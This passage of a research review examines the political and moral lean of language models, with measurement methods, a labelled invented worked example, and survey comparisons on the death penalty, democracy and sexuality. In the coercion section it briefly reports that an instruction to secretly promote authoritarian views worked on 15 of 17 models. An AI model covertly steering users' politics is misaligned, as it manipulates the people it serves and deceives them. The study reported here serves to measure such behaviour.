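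Even so, several tilts persist across methods. Most current models come out left of center on American partisan questions in multiple choice, in users' judgments and, less securely, in role-play. Nearly every model also still favors equality over authority and tradition when role-playing. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful check of how wording affects models' answers on policy. It gave three families of open models 239 statements from European voting guides, each in 72 versions that included negations and reversals, and sampled answers to every version 30 times. The models generally favored more social welfare, more environmental protection and a liberal society, but had almost no consistent position on law and order.

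A single score for how far left a model is fails these checks because it depends too much on how the question is worded, who asks it and who judges the answer.

### Where the lean comes from

Comparing a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with its post-trained version should show which stage produces the lean, but the results conflict. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which base models were often close to neutral and post-trained ones were further left. But in PoliticsBench, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, scored almost the same (25.7 and 26.1). Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public, already leaned in the same directions as the finished model.

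Part of the conflict may be a measurement artifact. Base models are bad at following instructions, so their answers to a questionnaire are erratic and average out near the middle. A base model with a weak lean can therefore score as neutral.

The training data suggest that both pretraining and post-training contribute to the skew. Ceron and colleagues used language models to classify samples of the data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of pretraining documents were politically engaged, but among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In the example conversations used for the first round of OLMo 3's post-training, the ratio was 6.3 to one. A separate count based on the politics of news outlets also showed a left-leaning imbalance in three of the four pretraining collections. Across eight policy areas, the positions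 in the pretraining data correlated with those of the base model at about 0.91, and the correlation was 0.96 after the first round of post-training. Eight areas is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that changing the data would change the model.

*Value Drifts* (2025) traced Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that training on example conversations generally establishes a model's values, while later training on preferred replies rarely changes them. The most likely explanation is that models pick up a mild lean from the written record, and a small, more one-sided set of examples then strengthens it. If so, the skew comes partly from who writes text and partly from developers' choices, and neither group is a random sample of the public.

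Post-training may also teach models how to respond when a prompt names a marginalized group, without teaching them to apply the same attitude elsewhere. Weeber and colleagues asked people and eleven models to rate invented individuals from descriptions. German respondents felt more distant from Muslims and from people from mainly Muslim countries, whereas some models rated Syrians more favorably than Poles or Ukrainians. These reversals of the human pattern were strongest in post-trained models, yet negative biases against marginalized groups still appeared in less explicit tests.

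### Neutrality as a design goal and a government rule

Developers now work to counter the lean. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude during training for matching written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also gives Claude standing instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions.

The US government has made neutrality a condition of its AI contracts. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user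 prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies had until March 2026 to add the principles to their procurement policies, and they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct violations. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

It sets no numerical test of neutrality, and it is unclear how the ban on *intentional* encoding applies to a lean that comes from pretraining data. Vendors must supply existing documentation, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and agencies may ask for the results of bias evaluations. When the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, drafted a standard contract clause, the Business Software Alliance objected that the standards were vague and that models give probabilistic answers. The version taking effect on 19 October included some changes the industry had requested (Robles 2026,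 *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Four days later the Pentagon issued its own procurement guidance in support of the two principles (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

It is unclear whether training a model for neutrality removes its political lean or only hides it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and concluded that post-training aligned it only superficially and left its partisan structure intact. Llama 3.1's post-training did not use reinforcement learning, which Anthropic uses to instil Claude's character traits, so the result may not apply to current commercial models.

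## How to compare a model's opinions with decades of attitude change

Strimling and colleagues measure moral change issue by issue, in log-odds per decade. Most measurements of value skew instead give a model's distance from Democrats or its position on a left–right scale, which can't be compared directly with those rates. Testing whether models lean the way attitudes have been moving requires measuring model skew and attitude change on the same issues and in the same units.

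### Trend, model gap and education gap

For any position, such as "homosexuality is justifiable", the comparison needs three numbers:

- The *trend* is the position's change rate, the growth in the log-odds of public support per decade.
- The *model gap* is the log-odds of the model's support minus the log-odds of the public's. If 40% of the public agrees and the model agrees in 75% of its answers, the gap is ln(75/25) − ln(40/60), or about 1.5.
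- The *education gap* is the log-odds of support among graduates minus the log-odds among non-graduates. With 60% support among graduates and 40% among non-graduates, it is about 0.8.

The trend is the change in public opinion per decade, and the gap is the distance between the model's opinion and the public's. A useful benchmark is a model that holds exactly the views the public will reach in 25 years if present rates continue. Its gap on each issue would be 2.5 times the trend on that issue. A model could be well to the left of the public without its gaps being even roughly proportional to the trends.

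The model's support is hard to measure because a model that agrees 100 times out of 100 has infinite log-odds. Researchers commonly fix this by adding half an answer to each side, which here gives ln(100.5/0.5), or 5.3. But 1,000 unanimous answers would give 7.6, so the size of the gap would partly depend on how many times they asked. They can reduce this problem by asking the model for a rating on a scale, or at least by using the same number of answers and wordings for every issue.

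Whether a model is ahead of the public also depends on which public it is compared with. A model that accepts homosexuality in 75% of its answers is ahead of a population where 40% of people accept it and behind one where 90% do. The trend, the public's support and the education gap should therefore come from the same countries and, as far as possible, from the same survey question. Computing the education gap within each country before averaging is also safer, because a pooled gap would partly measure the difference between countries with many graduates and countries with few.

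### Sign agreement and cosine similarity

The simplest comparison is *sign agreement*, the share of issues on which the model gap and the trend have the same sign. It hardly depends on how researchers handle unanimous answers, but it counts a tiny gap on an issue where opinion has barely changed as much as a large gap on one where opinion has changed quickly.

*Cosine similarity* takes size into account. Write *tᵢ* for the trend on issue *i* and *mᵢ* for the model gap. The cosine is

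cos(*t*, *m*) = Σ*tᵢmᵢ* / (√Σ*tᵢ*² × √Σ*mᵢ*²)

The cosine equals 1 when the gaps are proportional to the trends, 0 when the two lists have no overall relation, and −1 when they are exactly opposed. It depends on the pattern of the gaps, not their overall size, so the model that was 25 years ahead of the public and one that was 50 years ahead would both score 1.

Which side of an issue counts as support is an arbitrary choice, and it doesn't affect the cosine. If researchers replace "people should follow traditional gender roles" with "people should not follow traditional gender roles", a trend of −0.38 becomes +0.38 and a model gap of −1.5 becomes +1.5. The product of the two numbers is +0.57 either way, and their squares don't change either, so researchers can't change the result by reversing the wording of an issue.

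An ordinary correlation can change when an issue is reworded, because it measures each number from the average of its list, and rewording shifts that average. R Documentation's *Matrix and profile congruences and distances* includes an example that Jacob Cohen published in 1969, in which two people rate five items on a six-point scale. Reversing one item changes the correlation between their ratings from 0.67 to −0.37, while the cosine, measured from the midpoint of the scale, stays at 0.49. For trends and gaps, the equivalent of the midpoint is zero, which means no change or no difference.

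Strimling and colleagues avoid the problem by entering both opinions on every issue, with opposite signs. The average is then always zero, so the correlation equals the cosine. They compared the trends of two random halves of the world's societies and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.95, which are therefore on the same scale as the cosines below.

### A worked example

The trends in this table are real estimates from Strimling and colleagues' analysis of all their data. The model gaps and education gaps are invented, so the example is not evidence about any actual model.

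| Position | Trend (real) | Model gap (invented) | Education gap (invented) | Trend × model gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | +0.64 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +0.960 |
| Divorce is justifiable | +0.36 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.360 |
| Abortion is justifiable | +0.24 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.240 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.38 | −1.5 | −0.9 | +0.570 |
| Adultery is justifiable | −0.25 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.075 |
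| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | −0.24 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.240 |

The products in the last column add up to 1.815. The square root of the summed squares is 0.928 for the trends and 2.755 for the model gaps, so the cosine is 1.815 / (0.928 × 2.755), or about 0.71.

The signs agree on four of the six issues, which is weak evidence on its own because random signs would agree on at least four 34% of the time. The cosine looks more impressive because it falls inside the range that Strimling and colleagues found between random halves of the world's societies. A defender could fairly describe this model as leaning the way the world has been moving.

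But the same calculation with the education gap gives a cosine of about 0.99, and all six signs agree. This invented model's opinions are an exaggerated version of graduates' opinions. They resemble the trend largely because graduates' opinions do too (the cosine between the trend and the education gap is 0.64). A model can therefore match the trend closely but match the opinions of one social class even more closely.

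The first four issues can't separate the two explanations. On those four, the model's cosine similarity is 0.97 with the trend and 1.00 with the education gap. Adding more issues of this kind would raise the match with the trend without making it better evidence. Adultery and immigrants' rights are the *diagnostic issues*, because the trend and educated opinion point in different directions on them. Across those two, the model's cosine similarity is −0.87 with the trend and 1.00 with the education gap.

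A regression expresses this in years. Fitting the model gaps to the trend alone puts the model about 21 years ahead of the public. Fitting them to both the trend and the education gap puts it less than four years ahead, with the rest of its lean equal to 1.6 times the education gap. Six issues are far too few for a serious regression, but a regression on several dozen would be more informative than two separate cosines.

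Such a result can be fragile. Homosexuality alone accounts for more than half of the total of 1.815, and without it the cosine with the trend drops to 0.55. The diagnostic issues have the least certain trends of the six. The cosine with the trend rises to 0.82 if we use Strimling and colleagues' stricter estimate of −0.16 for immigrants' rights and, as the ISSP data suggest, zero for adultery. The education gap would still be the better match, but a real study would need diagnostic issues with much more certain trends.

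### What models know about changing attitudes

Several recent studies use decades of survey data to test whether language models can describe how a population's attitudes changed, not to compare those changes with the models' own opinions.

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp asked four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) what share of a population would choose each answer to ten World Values Survey questions. They then compared the resulting positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map with the surveyed positions of 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models missed its latest surveyed position by 0.15 to 0.24 map units on average. That is fairly accurate, since the average country sits 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The errors ranged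 from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand.

The researchers also looked for the survey that best matched each undated placement. That survey was older than the latest one by an average of 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude. These lags may be partly an artifact, because a placement can match an old survey but not a future one, so random error can only produce a lag. Picking surveys at random would give an average lag of more than one wave, compared with 0.67 to 0.97 waves for the models. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen also placed countries further toward self-expression than the surveys did, which is the direction most of the countries were moving in. This would be unexpected if the models were simply out of date.

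The evidence that models understate change is stronger. When the prompts named the year of each survey, the models moved countries in roughly the right direction, with a median cosine of 0.71 to 0.89 across models. But for the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models' typical movement was only 45% (Claude) to 68% (Qwen) of the real movement. The models overstated the movement of four countries that had barely moved.

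Those cosines raise the same difficulty as the 0.71 in the worked example. Nearly every country in the sample moved toward secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by applying that one pattern everywhere. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp therefore shuffled the changes each model gave across periods, for example comparing its change for 2005 to 2012 with the real change from 2012 to 2017. If a model's answers reflected when a country changed, shuffling should weaken the match. The cosine fell by 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude, though Claude's result was barely significant. GPT-5.5 and Qwen showed no clear difference. The test has little power for countries with three surveys, which offer only two changes to swap. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, GPT-5.5 also passed the test, but Qwen still didn't.

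Reversals are a harder test, because a model that reproduces only the general trend will get them wrong. Six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) had reversed direction on the map. The researchers counted a success if the model's path for a country turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. The four models met this standard in 4 of 24 cases: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe also reversed at the right date, but it covered only 19% of the distance.

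In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions using individual questions instead of map positions. They assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each pair giving the answers to one question in an older and a newer year. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, predicted the full distribution of answers for both years. To avoid penalising gaps in a model's knowledge, the researchers kept only the three-quarters of questions about which each model had the most knowledge.

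Where opinion had shifted between two years, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the real answers from the same year in 80% to 87% of pairs, so the models usually described the country in much the same way for both dates. Naming the year improved 20% to 44% of predictions and made a similar share worse, but naming the older year helped on average when opinion had changed a great deal. When the real shifts were larger, models predicted their direction more accurately but captured a smaller proportion of their size.

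The results by topic are the most relevant to comparing models with moral history. For the larger shifts, models predicted the right direction in 82% to 94% of cases on family and life priorities, but in only about 50% on democracy and social inequality, which is no better than chance. Some shifts on democracy went against the liberal direction. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people calling army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. Models may be applying a familiar pattern of liberalisation to subjects it doesn't fit, but changes in political opinion may also be less regular and harder to predict.

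In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three waves of the World Values Survey on 75 shared questions, and both models fitted the latest wave best. This result differs from the finding of a lag mostly because of method. Daryani and her coauthors found the lag when they matched each country separately, but when they averaged over countries, the latest wave fitted best in their study too. Liu and his coauthors also used only countries that the models already represented fairly well, which may have favored the latest wave. They suggest that models resemble recent opinion because present-day annotators judge the models' replies during post-training and because recent text is easier to obtain.

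These findings concern how models represent public opinion, not the models' own stance, so a model that describes Thailand as it was some years ago doesn't necessarily hold old-fashioned views. Liu, Kaneko and Chu come closest to measuring a model's default outlook, since their basic prompt doesn't tell it to speak for a country. But they ask for percentages across the answer options, which suits describing a population better than stating an opinion. A comparison with moral history has to take the trend from surveys, because a model's own account of past opinion would understate the changes and miss most of the reversals.

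### What a direct test would need

A direct test would ask models for their own stance on questions that surveys have repeated for decades, without naming a country, a year or the person asking. Each question would need several wordings, including reversed ones, since models can change sides when the framing changes. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests for this with 115,000 pairs of prompts built from the sections of Wikipedia that cover controversies. The prompts in each pair frame opposite sides of a debate, and a judge model scores whether the replies express the same view. Leading models varied widely in their consistency. If a model's stance on an issue flips with the framing, a single figure for the gap between the model and survey respondents on that issue means little.

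Researchers should report refusals in a separate column. Dropping them would leave only the issues on which a model answers, and those are unlikely to be a random selection. Researchers should also report the results with forced answers, to show how much the results depend on how refusals are handled.

Comparing only the most common answers would miss most of the change. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs in which opinion had shifted. Researchers would need the full distribution of the public's answers, split by education, from the same surveys that supply the trend.

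The choice of issues probably matters more than any of this. Researchers would have to fix the list before seeing the models' answers and include as many diagnostic issues as possible. They should also report how much the cosines vary when they resample the issues, since a result that rests on one or two of them is weak evidence. Near-duplicate questions are a particular danger. Strimling and colleagues' data contain one question on whether homosexuality is justifiable and another on whether homosexual relations are wrong, so a list with both would count the fastest-moving subject twice.

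Yakura and colleagues came closest to such a test by collecting talkie's and GPT-5.5's own verdicts. But they did not compare these verdicts with those of graduates, and we would expect the same contrast between the two models whether GPT-5.5 follows the trend or the views of today's graduates.

### Training models to follow or predict moral change

Some researchers have used the historical record to train models as well as test them. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the risk of *value lock-in*, in which AI systems reinforce today's moral views, including the mistaken ones, and so prevent them from changing. It proposes "progress alignment", which means training models to learn how moral views develop over time.

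The team collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English. For each of nine centuries they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one small and one large, to stand in for the people of the time. They summarised each model's values as 19 numbers, using 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, principles and worldviews. An AI system in the framework then faces three tasks:

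- *Follow*: keep its values close to those of each century's stand-in as the centuries pass.
- *Predict*: come close to the values of later centuries, having seen only the earlier ones.
- *Coevolve*: interact with a stand-in whose values it also influences, so that the stand-in moves toward the values of later centuries.

The cosine similarity between the lists of 19 numbers determines the score. The researchers tried retraining a model on each new century's preferences, and projecting past changes forward and training on the projection. Neither approach was consistently better. On the prediction task, projection scored higher with one standard training method (29.5 against 23.3) and slightly lower with another (31.3 against 31.7). The researchers call these results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

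The models used as stand-ins for past centuries are a more basic problem. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on thirteenth-century text, and Qiu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Their cosine similarities also compare value positions rather than changes in values, so a model could score well by sharing the values that the centuries have in common.

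The framework also makes the contested assumption that the long-run trend is moral progress. Its paper says it makes no prior assumptions about the direction of moral progress, but its "measure of progress" on the prediction task rewards closeness to later centuries. If a later century had adopted a worse view on some subject, a model would gain points for anticipating it.

Newer historical models avoid the contamination. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM from scratch on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913 and restricted its example replies to vocabulary found in the historical sources. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946, so researchers could compare successive dates within one family of models.

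Historical language models are still poor substitutes for opinion surveys. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they gave to authentic answers, but commercial models wrote better answers of their own. No model was fully persuasive. Yakura and colleagues caution that even a model with no later text in its training data would not establish what the population of its time believed.

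*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a loop in which a model learns from its users and the users learn from the model. Each user's opinion comes back through the model looking like independent evidence, so the user counts it twice. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if the number of users, multiplied by the weight the model gives each user's belief and by the weight each user gives the model's, is greater than 1. With 100 users, two weights just above 0.1 are enough. The proof assumes that users never discover the double counting or check facts elsewhere. In real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found lasting drops in the diversity of users' concepts after new versions came out, though in some cases diversity rose.

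*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose personal assistants keep a running average of their past values and pull them back toward it. A strong, constant pull made people adapt too slowly as social conditions changed, and an adaptive pull reduced the problem. A person may not notice this lag, because an assistant that agrees with its user still seems trustworthy while both fall behind. The simulation has built-in rules for which values suit each set of conditions, so it isn't evidence about which real changes people ought to make.

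If models do influence opinion on this scale, comparing them with moral history will get harder. Strimling and colleagues' survey data end in 2022 at the latest, before many people had used a chatbot, so models can't have shaped those trends. In later survey rounds, models and the public could agree partly because people had been talking to the models.

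## Slavery, equal citizenship, torture, execution and democracy

The claim of a liberal trend rests mainly on reforms that predate opinion polling, and slavery is the clearest case. Aristotle treated the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting or war, and the Book of Exodus spares a master from punishment if the slave he has beaten gets up after a day or two. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* quotes both to show how far opinion has moved. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888, and slavery is now illegal in every country.

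Equal citizenship came later. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and many Western countries followed around 1920, but Switzerland did not until 1971. Many American states required separate schools for black and white children until the federal courts and Congress ended legal segregation in the 1950s and 1960s. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958 and 94% in 2021. Approval rose by 0.94 log-odds per decade, faster than the worldwide rise in acceptance of homosexuality.

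Torture was once an ordinary part of criminal procedure in much of Europe. Courts tortured suspected witches until they confessed and named others, whom the courts could then torture. European states mostly dropped the practice from their laws in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Police and soldiers in many countries still torture people, but governments now usually deny it.

### Why agreement on slavery says little

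Current models condemn slavery, segregation and judicial torture, and they defend women's right to vote. Almost everyone alive today agrees, so models show no value skew on these issues.

The model gap is not useful here because, when a model always gives the same answer, the gap depends on how many times researchers ask the question. If 99% of the public condemns slavery and a model always does, the gap changes from −1.6 after ten answers to +3.0 after a thousand.

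A better measure wouldn't help much. A model would condemn slavery whether it copied the average living person, American conservatives or professors, so its answer doesn't show which of them it resembles. Adding four such settled reforms to the worked example would still raise the invented model's agreement with the trend from four of six issues to eight of ten.

A model that defended slavery would clearly be out of line with the trend, so these issues can expose a failure. They are also good evidence that a long-run trend exists, but they can't show that the skew of models follows it.

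People still disagree about whether torture is ever acceptable. Hardly anyone wants courts to extract confessions by force, but in an early 2017 Pew survey, 48% of Americans said torture was acceptable in some circumstances when fighting terrorism.

### The death penalty

Capital punishment is still contested, so models can differ from the public on it. The law has moved a long way toward abolition. According to Amnesty International's *Death penalty report 2025*, 16 countries had abolished the death penalty for all crimes in 1977, and 113 had done so by the end of 2025. Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 145, including countries that have abolished it only in practice.

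Governments executed at least 2,707 people in 2025, the most since 1981, not counting the thousands that Amnesty International believes China executed. Iran carried out at least 2,159 of these executions. The number of countries that execute people stayed near its recent low, so a few governments account for the increase. But Motazedi (2026), in *Amnesty International Global Report (2025)*, notes that no country abolished the death penalty in 2025, and that Chad and Peru set up commissions to consider bringing it back.

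Laws are an imperfect guide to what people think. France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when most French people still supported it. Strimling and colleagues give no global rate of change in opinion on execution to compare with the legal record.

The United States has the longest series of polls on the death penalty. *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* (Miller, 2026) gives Gallup's figures for support as 42% in 1966, 80% in 1994 and 49% in 2026, when 45% were opposed. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that the latest reading is the first below 50% since 1971. Support therefore rose by 0.61 log-odds per decade up to 1994 and has fallen by 0.45 per decade since. Over the whole sixty years it has risen very slightly, so the strong liberal trend since 1994 disappears when the series is measured from 1966.

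Recent polls also disagree about the level of support. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report 66% support in Pew's July 2026 polling, up from 60% in April 2021 but about the same as in 2019 and 2020. Most of the difference from Gallup is probably due to method. Pew now polls mostly online, and when it ran online and telephone surveys side by side in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points higher online. Gallup also polled after a failed execution in Tennessee, which may have lowered its figure. The share of Americans who call the death penalty morally unacceptable has barely changed, at 39% in May 2026 against 40% in 2020 and 2021, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

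Models are much more opposed to the death penalty than the public is. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine leading models neutrally worded questions on 107 contentious issues and had them choose between two positions on each. On average, 17.3% of the answers favored the death penalty and 82% opposed it. The other figures in this table come from Oliphant and Cerda's survey.

| Who answered | Share in favor of the death penalty |
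|---|---|
| Americans with a high school education or less | 71% |
| Americans with some college education | 69% |
| Americans with a college degree but no postgraduate degree | 62% |
| Americans with a postgraduate degree | 52% |
| Democrats with a postgraduate degree | 36% |
| Models (forced choice) | 17% |

The models' views are further from the public's than those of any group in Pew's breakdown. If support keeps falling at its average rate since 1994, American opinion will take about 34 years to reach the models' position, measured from Gallup's 49%. That comparison is rough, because a model with a slight preference may give the same answer nearly every time, whereas a population with a slight preference splits fairly evenly. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) used a different test and found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash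 also opposed the death penalty, in Japanese, English, Spanish and French. GPT-4o mini's opposition was weakest in Japanese, and Japan still carries out executions.

The skew against the death penalty is real, but we can't tell from it whether models follow the historical trend or educated opinion. Graduates oppose the death penalty more than other Americans do, and both world law and American opinion since 1994 have moved toward abolition, so both explanations predict that models would oppose it. In Pew Research Center's *Views of administration of capital punishment by age, education, and race* (2026), 57% of postgraduates call the death penalty morally justified, compared with 71% of people with a high school education or less.

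Support for the death penalty falls with education much more among Democrats than among Republicans. It drops from 60% of Democrats with a high school education or less to 36% of those with a postgraduate degree, but only from 87% to 81% among Republicans. Opposition to execution is therefore typical of educated Democrats but much less typical of educated people in general. If models learned their position from graduates, they learned it from Democratic graduates.

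A model's general political lean doesn't reliably indicate its view of execution. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked each of 7,434 Americans about four of 20 issues and found that views on the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal–conservative dimension. This finding seems to conflict with the 33-point gap between the parties in Pew's survey, and the study recruited its participants through the online platform Prolific, not by random sampling. Even so, newer models need to be tested directly on this issue. The study also found that people on the liberal side of issues generally preferred the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick, but that preference alone doesn't show where those models stand on execution.

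### Democracy since its advance stopped

Huemer counted no genuine democracies in 1800 but found that democracy had since spread to about half of the world's countries. He wrote that it "appears poised to take over the globe", but it hasn't done so. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which rates political systems using thousands of expert assessments, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024 and estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, recorded a nineteenth consecutive year of decline in global freedom in 2024.

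About half of all countries are still democracies by V-Dem's count, so Huemer's figure has held up better than his forecast. The decline looks worse when measured by population, partly because V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy.

Models generally seem to favor democratic values, according to earlier work cited in *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026). This preference matches the trend toward democracy over the last two centuries but goes against the trend away from it over roughly the last two decades.

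A defender can reasonably choose the longer period, since democracy has recovered from worse declines. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 29 democracies in 1922 and 12 in 1942, and the number later rose far above its old peak. But the defender then has to use the longer period for every issue, because picking whichever period fits the model's views would make the match meaningless. Over the longer period, the trend in American opinion on execution disappears.

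Counts of democratic governments are also weak evidence about attitudes. An elected leader can take control of the courts and the press without voters changing their minds about democracy. Attitudes do sometimes move backwards, as in Bangladesh, where far fewer people now call army rule "very bad" than in the 1990s, but one country doesn't establish a global change. If support for democracy fell widely while graduates still supported it, democracy would become a diagnostic issue and a much better test of models than slavery.

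### Coercion for a good end

A model can condemn torture and dictatorship in general and still excuse coercion in a particular case. Einwiller and colleagues looked for this in 17 models from the United States, Europe, China and Russia. They tested the models with statements from 15 psychological questionnaires, 120 short scenarios in which the model chose how to act, and 1,000 realistic writing requests on political subjects. They scored three components of authoritarianism: aggression (support for harming people when a proper authority approves it), submission (deference to authority), and conventionalism (strong attachment to traditional norms).

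All the models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements, but they expressed such views much less in realistic writing, at rates of about 1% to 8%. Aggression, by contrast, was very low when models discussed the statements in their own words and high when they chose actions in the scenarios. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to avoid aggressive statements without preparing them for unfamiliar situations. If so, a model's stated opposition to state violence would not reliably predict the advice it gives an official trying to stop a riot.

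The questionnaire results are less alarming than they seem. Conventionalism was widespread, but a preference for tradition doesn't imply support for dictatorship. Einwiller and colleagues also compare the models with an ideal score of zero, not with ordinary people, so the results don't show that models are more authoritarian than the public. Multiple-choice answers had no correlation with behavior in realistic writing (0.01). Open answers had a stronger correlation (0.65), but the model judges identified only 38% of the authoritarian ones, and estimates corrected for the misses have very wide intervals. The estimate for Grok 4.1 Fast is 52%, with an interval from 34% to 100%.

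In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about good ends. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, in normal times or during an emergency, and translated them into seven other languages. The models' answers were scored from 1 (strongly rejecting the measure) to 5 (strongly endorsing it).

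In normal times, most models rejected severe restrictions on rights. They became more accepting when the government had declared an emergency because of civil unrest, and much more so after a natural disaster. They accepted restrictions most readily on property, freedom of movement and education, and least readily on freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law.

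This pattern is not obviously illiberal. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on these rights, governments may restrict movement in an emergency but may never torture or enslave anyone. A model that accepts compulsory evacuation before a flood but rejects torture is close to the position of human rights lawyers. The differences between languages are harder to defend, because most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English for the same scenarios.

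Samway and colleagues also had four people rate 20 of the scenarios. No model differed significantly from these raters when answering with a number, but nine of eleven did when answering in a paragraph, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more than the raters had. This suggests that a survey-style question can make a model look closer to human opinion than it is in conversation, though the comparison doesn't measure skew because four raters can't represent the public.

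Instructions from whoever deploys a model can matter more than the model's default views. Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest average score, 2.27, but it endorsed nearly everything after Samway and colleagues told it to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. In Einwiller and colleagues' tests, an instruction to secretly promote authoritarian views worked on 15 of the 17 models, all except Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5. They add that a developer could train a model always to oppose the death penalty without making it less authoritarian in other ways. The 82% of answers against execution may therefore reflect a general aversion to state violence, or just a learned answer to a familiar question.

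## Sexuality, gender, family and religious authority

Models seem to match moral history best on sexual and family questions. Worldwide acceptance of homosexuality has grown faster than support for any other position in the table of global change rates, and current models accept it. Graduates also tend to accept it, so this agreement doesn't show whether models follow the trend or educated opinion. Opinion on related subjects has moved slowly, stood still or reversed, which makes them a harder test.

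### Sexual and family attitudes in Britain and the United States

The British Social Attitudes survey has asked about sex and family life since 1983. The table combines some of the survey's results with Gallup's American figures. Change rates are in log-odds per decade. Everyone who did not give the listed answer is counted as an opponent.

| Opinion | First figure | Latest figure | Change rate |
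|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" | 17% (1983) | 67% (2022) | +0.59 |
| Britain: sex before marriage is "not wrong at all" | 42% (1983) | 78% (2022) | +0.41 |
| Britain: the law should allow abortion if the woman does not want the child | 37% (1983) | 76% (2022) | +0.43 |
| Britain: men should earn money and women should look after the home | 48% (1987) | 9% (2022) | −0.64 |
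| US: gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 40% (2001) | 62% (2026) | +0.36 |
| US: divorce is morally acceptable | 59% (2001) | 76% (2025) | +0.33 |
| US: abortion is morally acceptable | 42% (2001) | 49% (2025) | +0.12 |

In Britain, acceptance of same-sex relations fell to 11% in 1987, during the AIDS epidemic, before it began a long rise. The survey also replaced face-to-face interviews with mainly online questionnaires in 2020, which may have changed some answers. But the changes in British attitudes are so large that the new method is unlikely to explain more than a small part of them.

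The two countries differ most on abortion. In Britain, support for it rose about as fast as acceptance of premarital sex. In the United States, support rose only a third as fast as acceptance of gay relations.

### Model answers on homosexuality and women's roles

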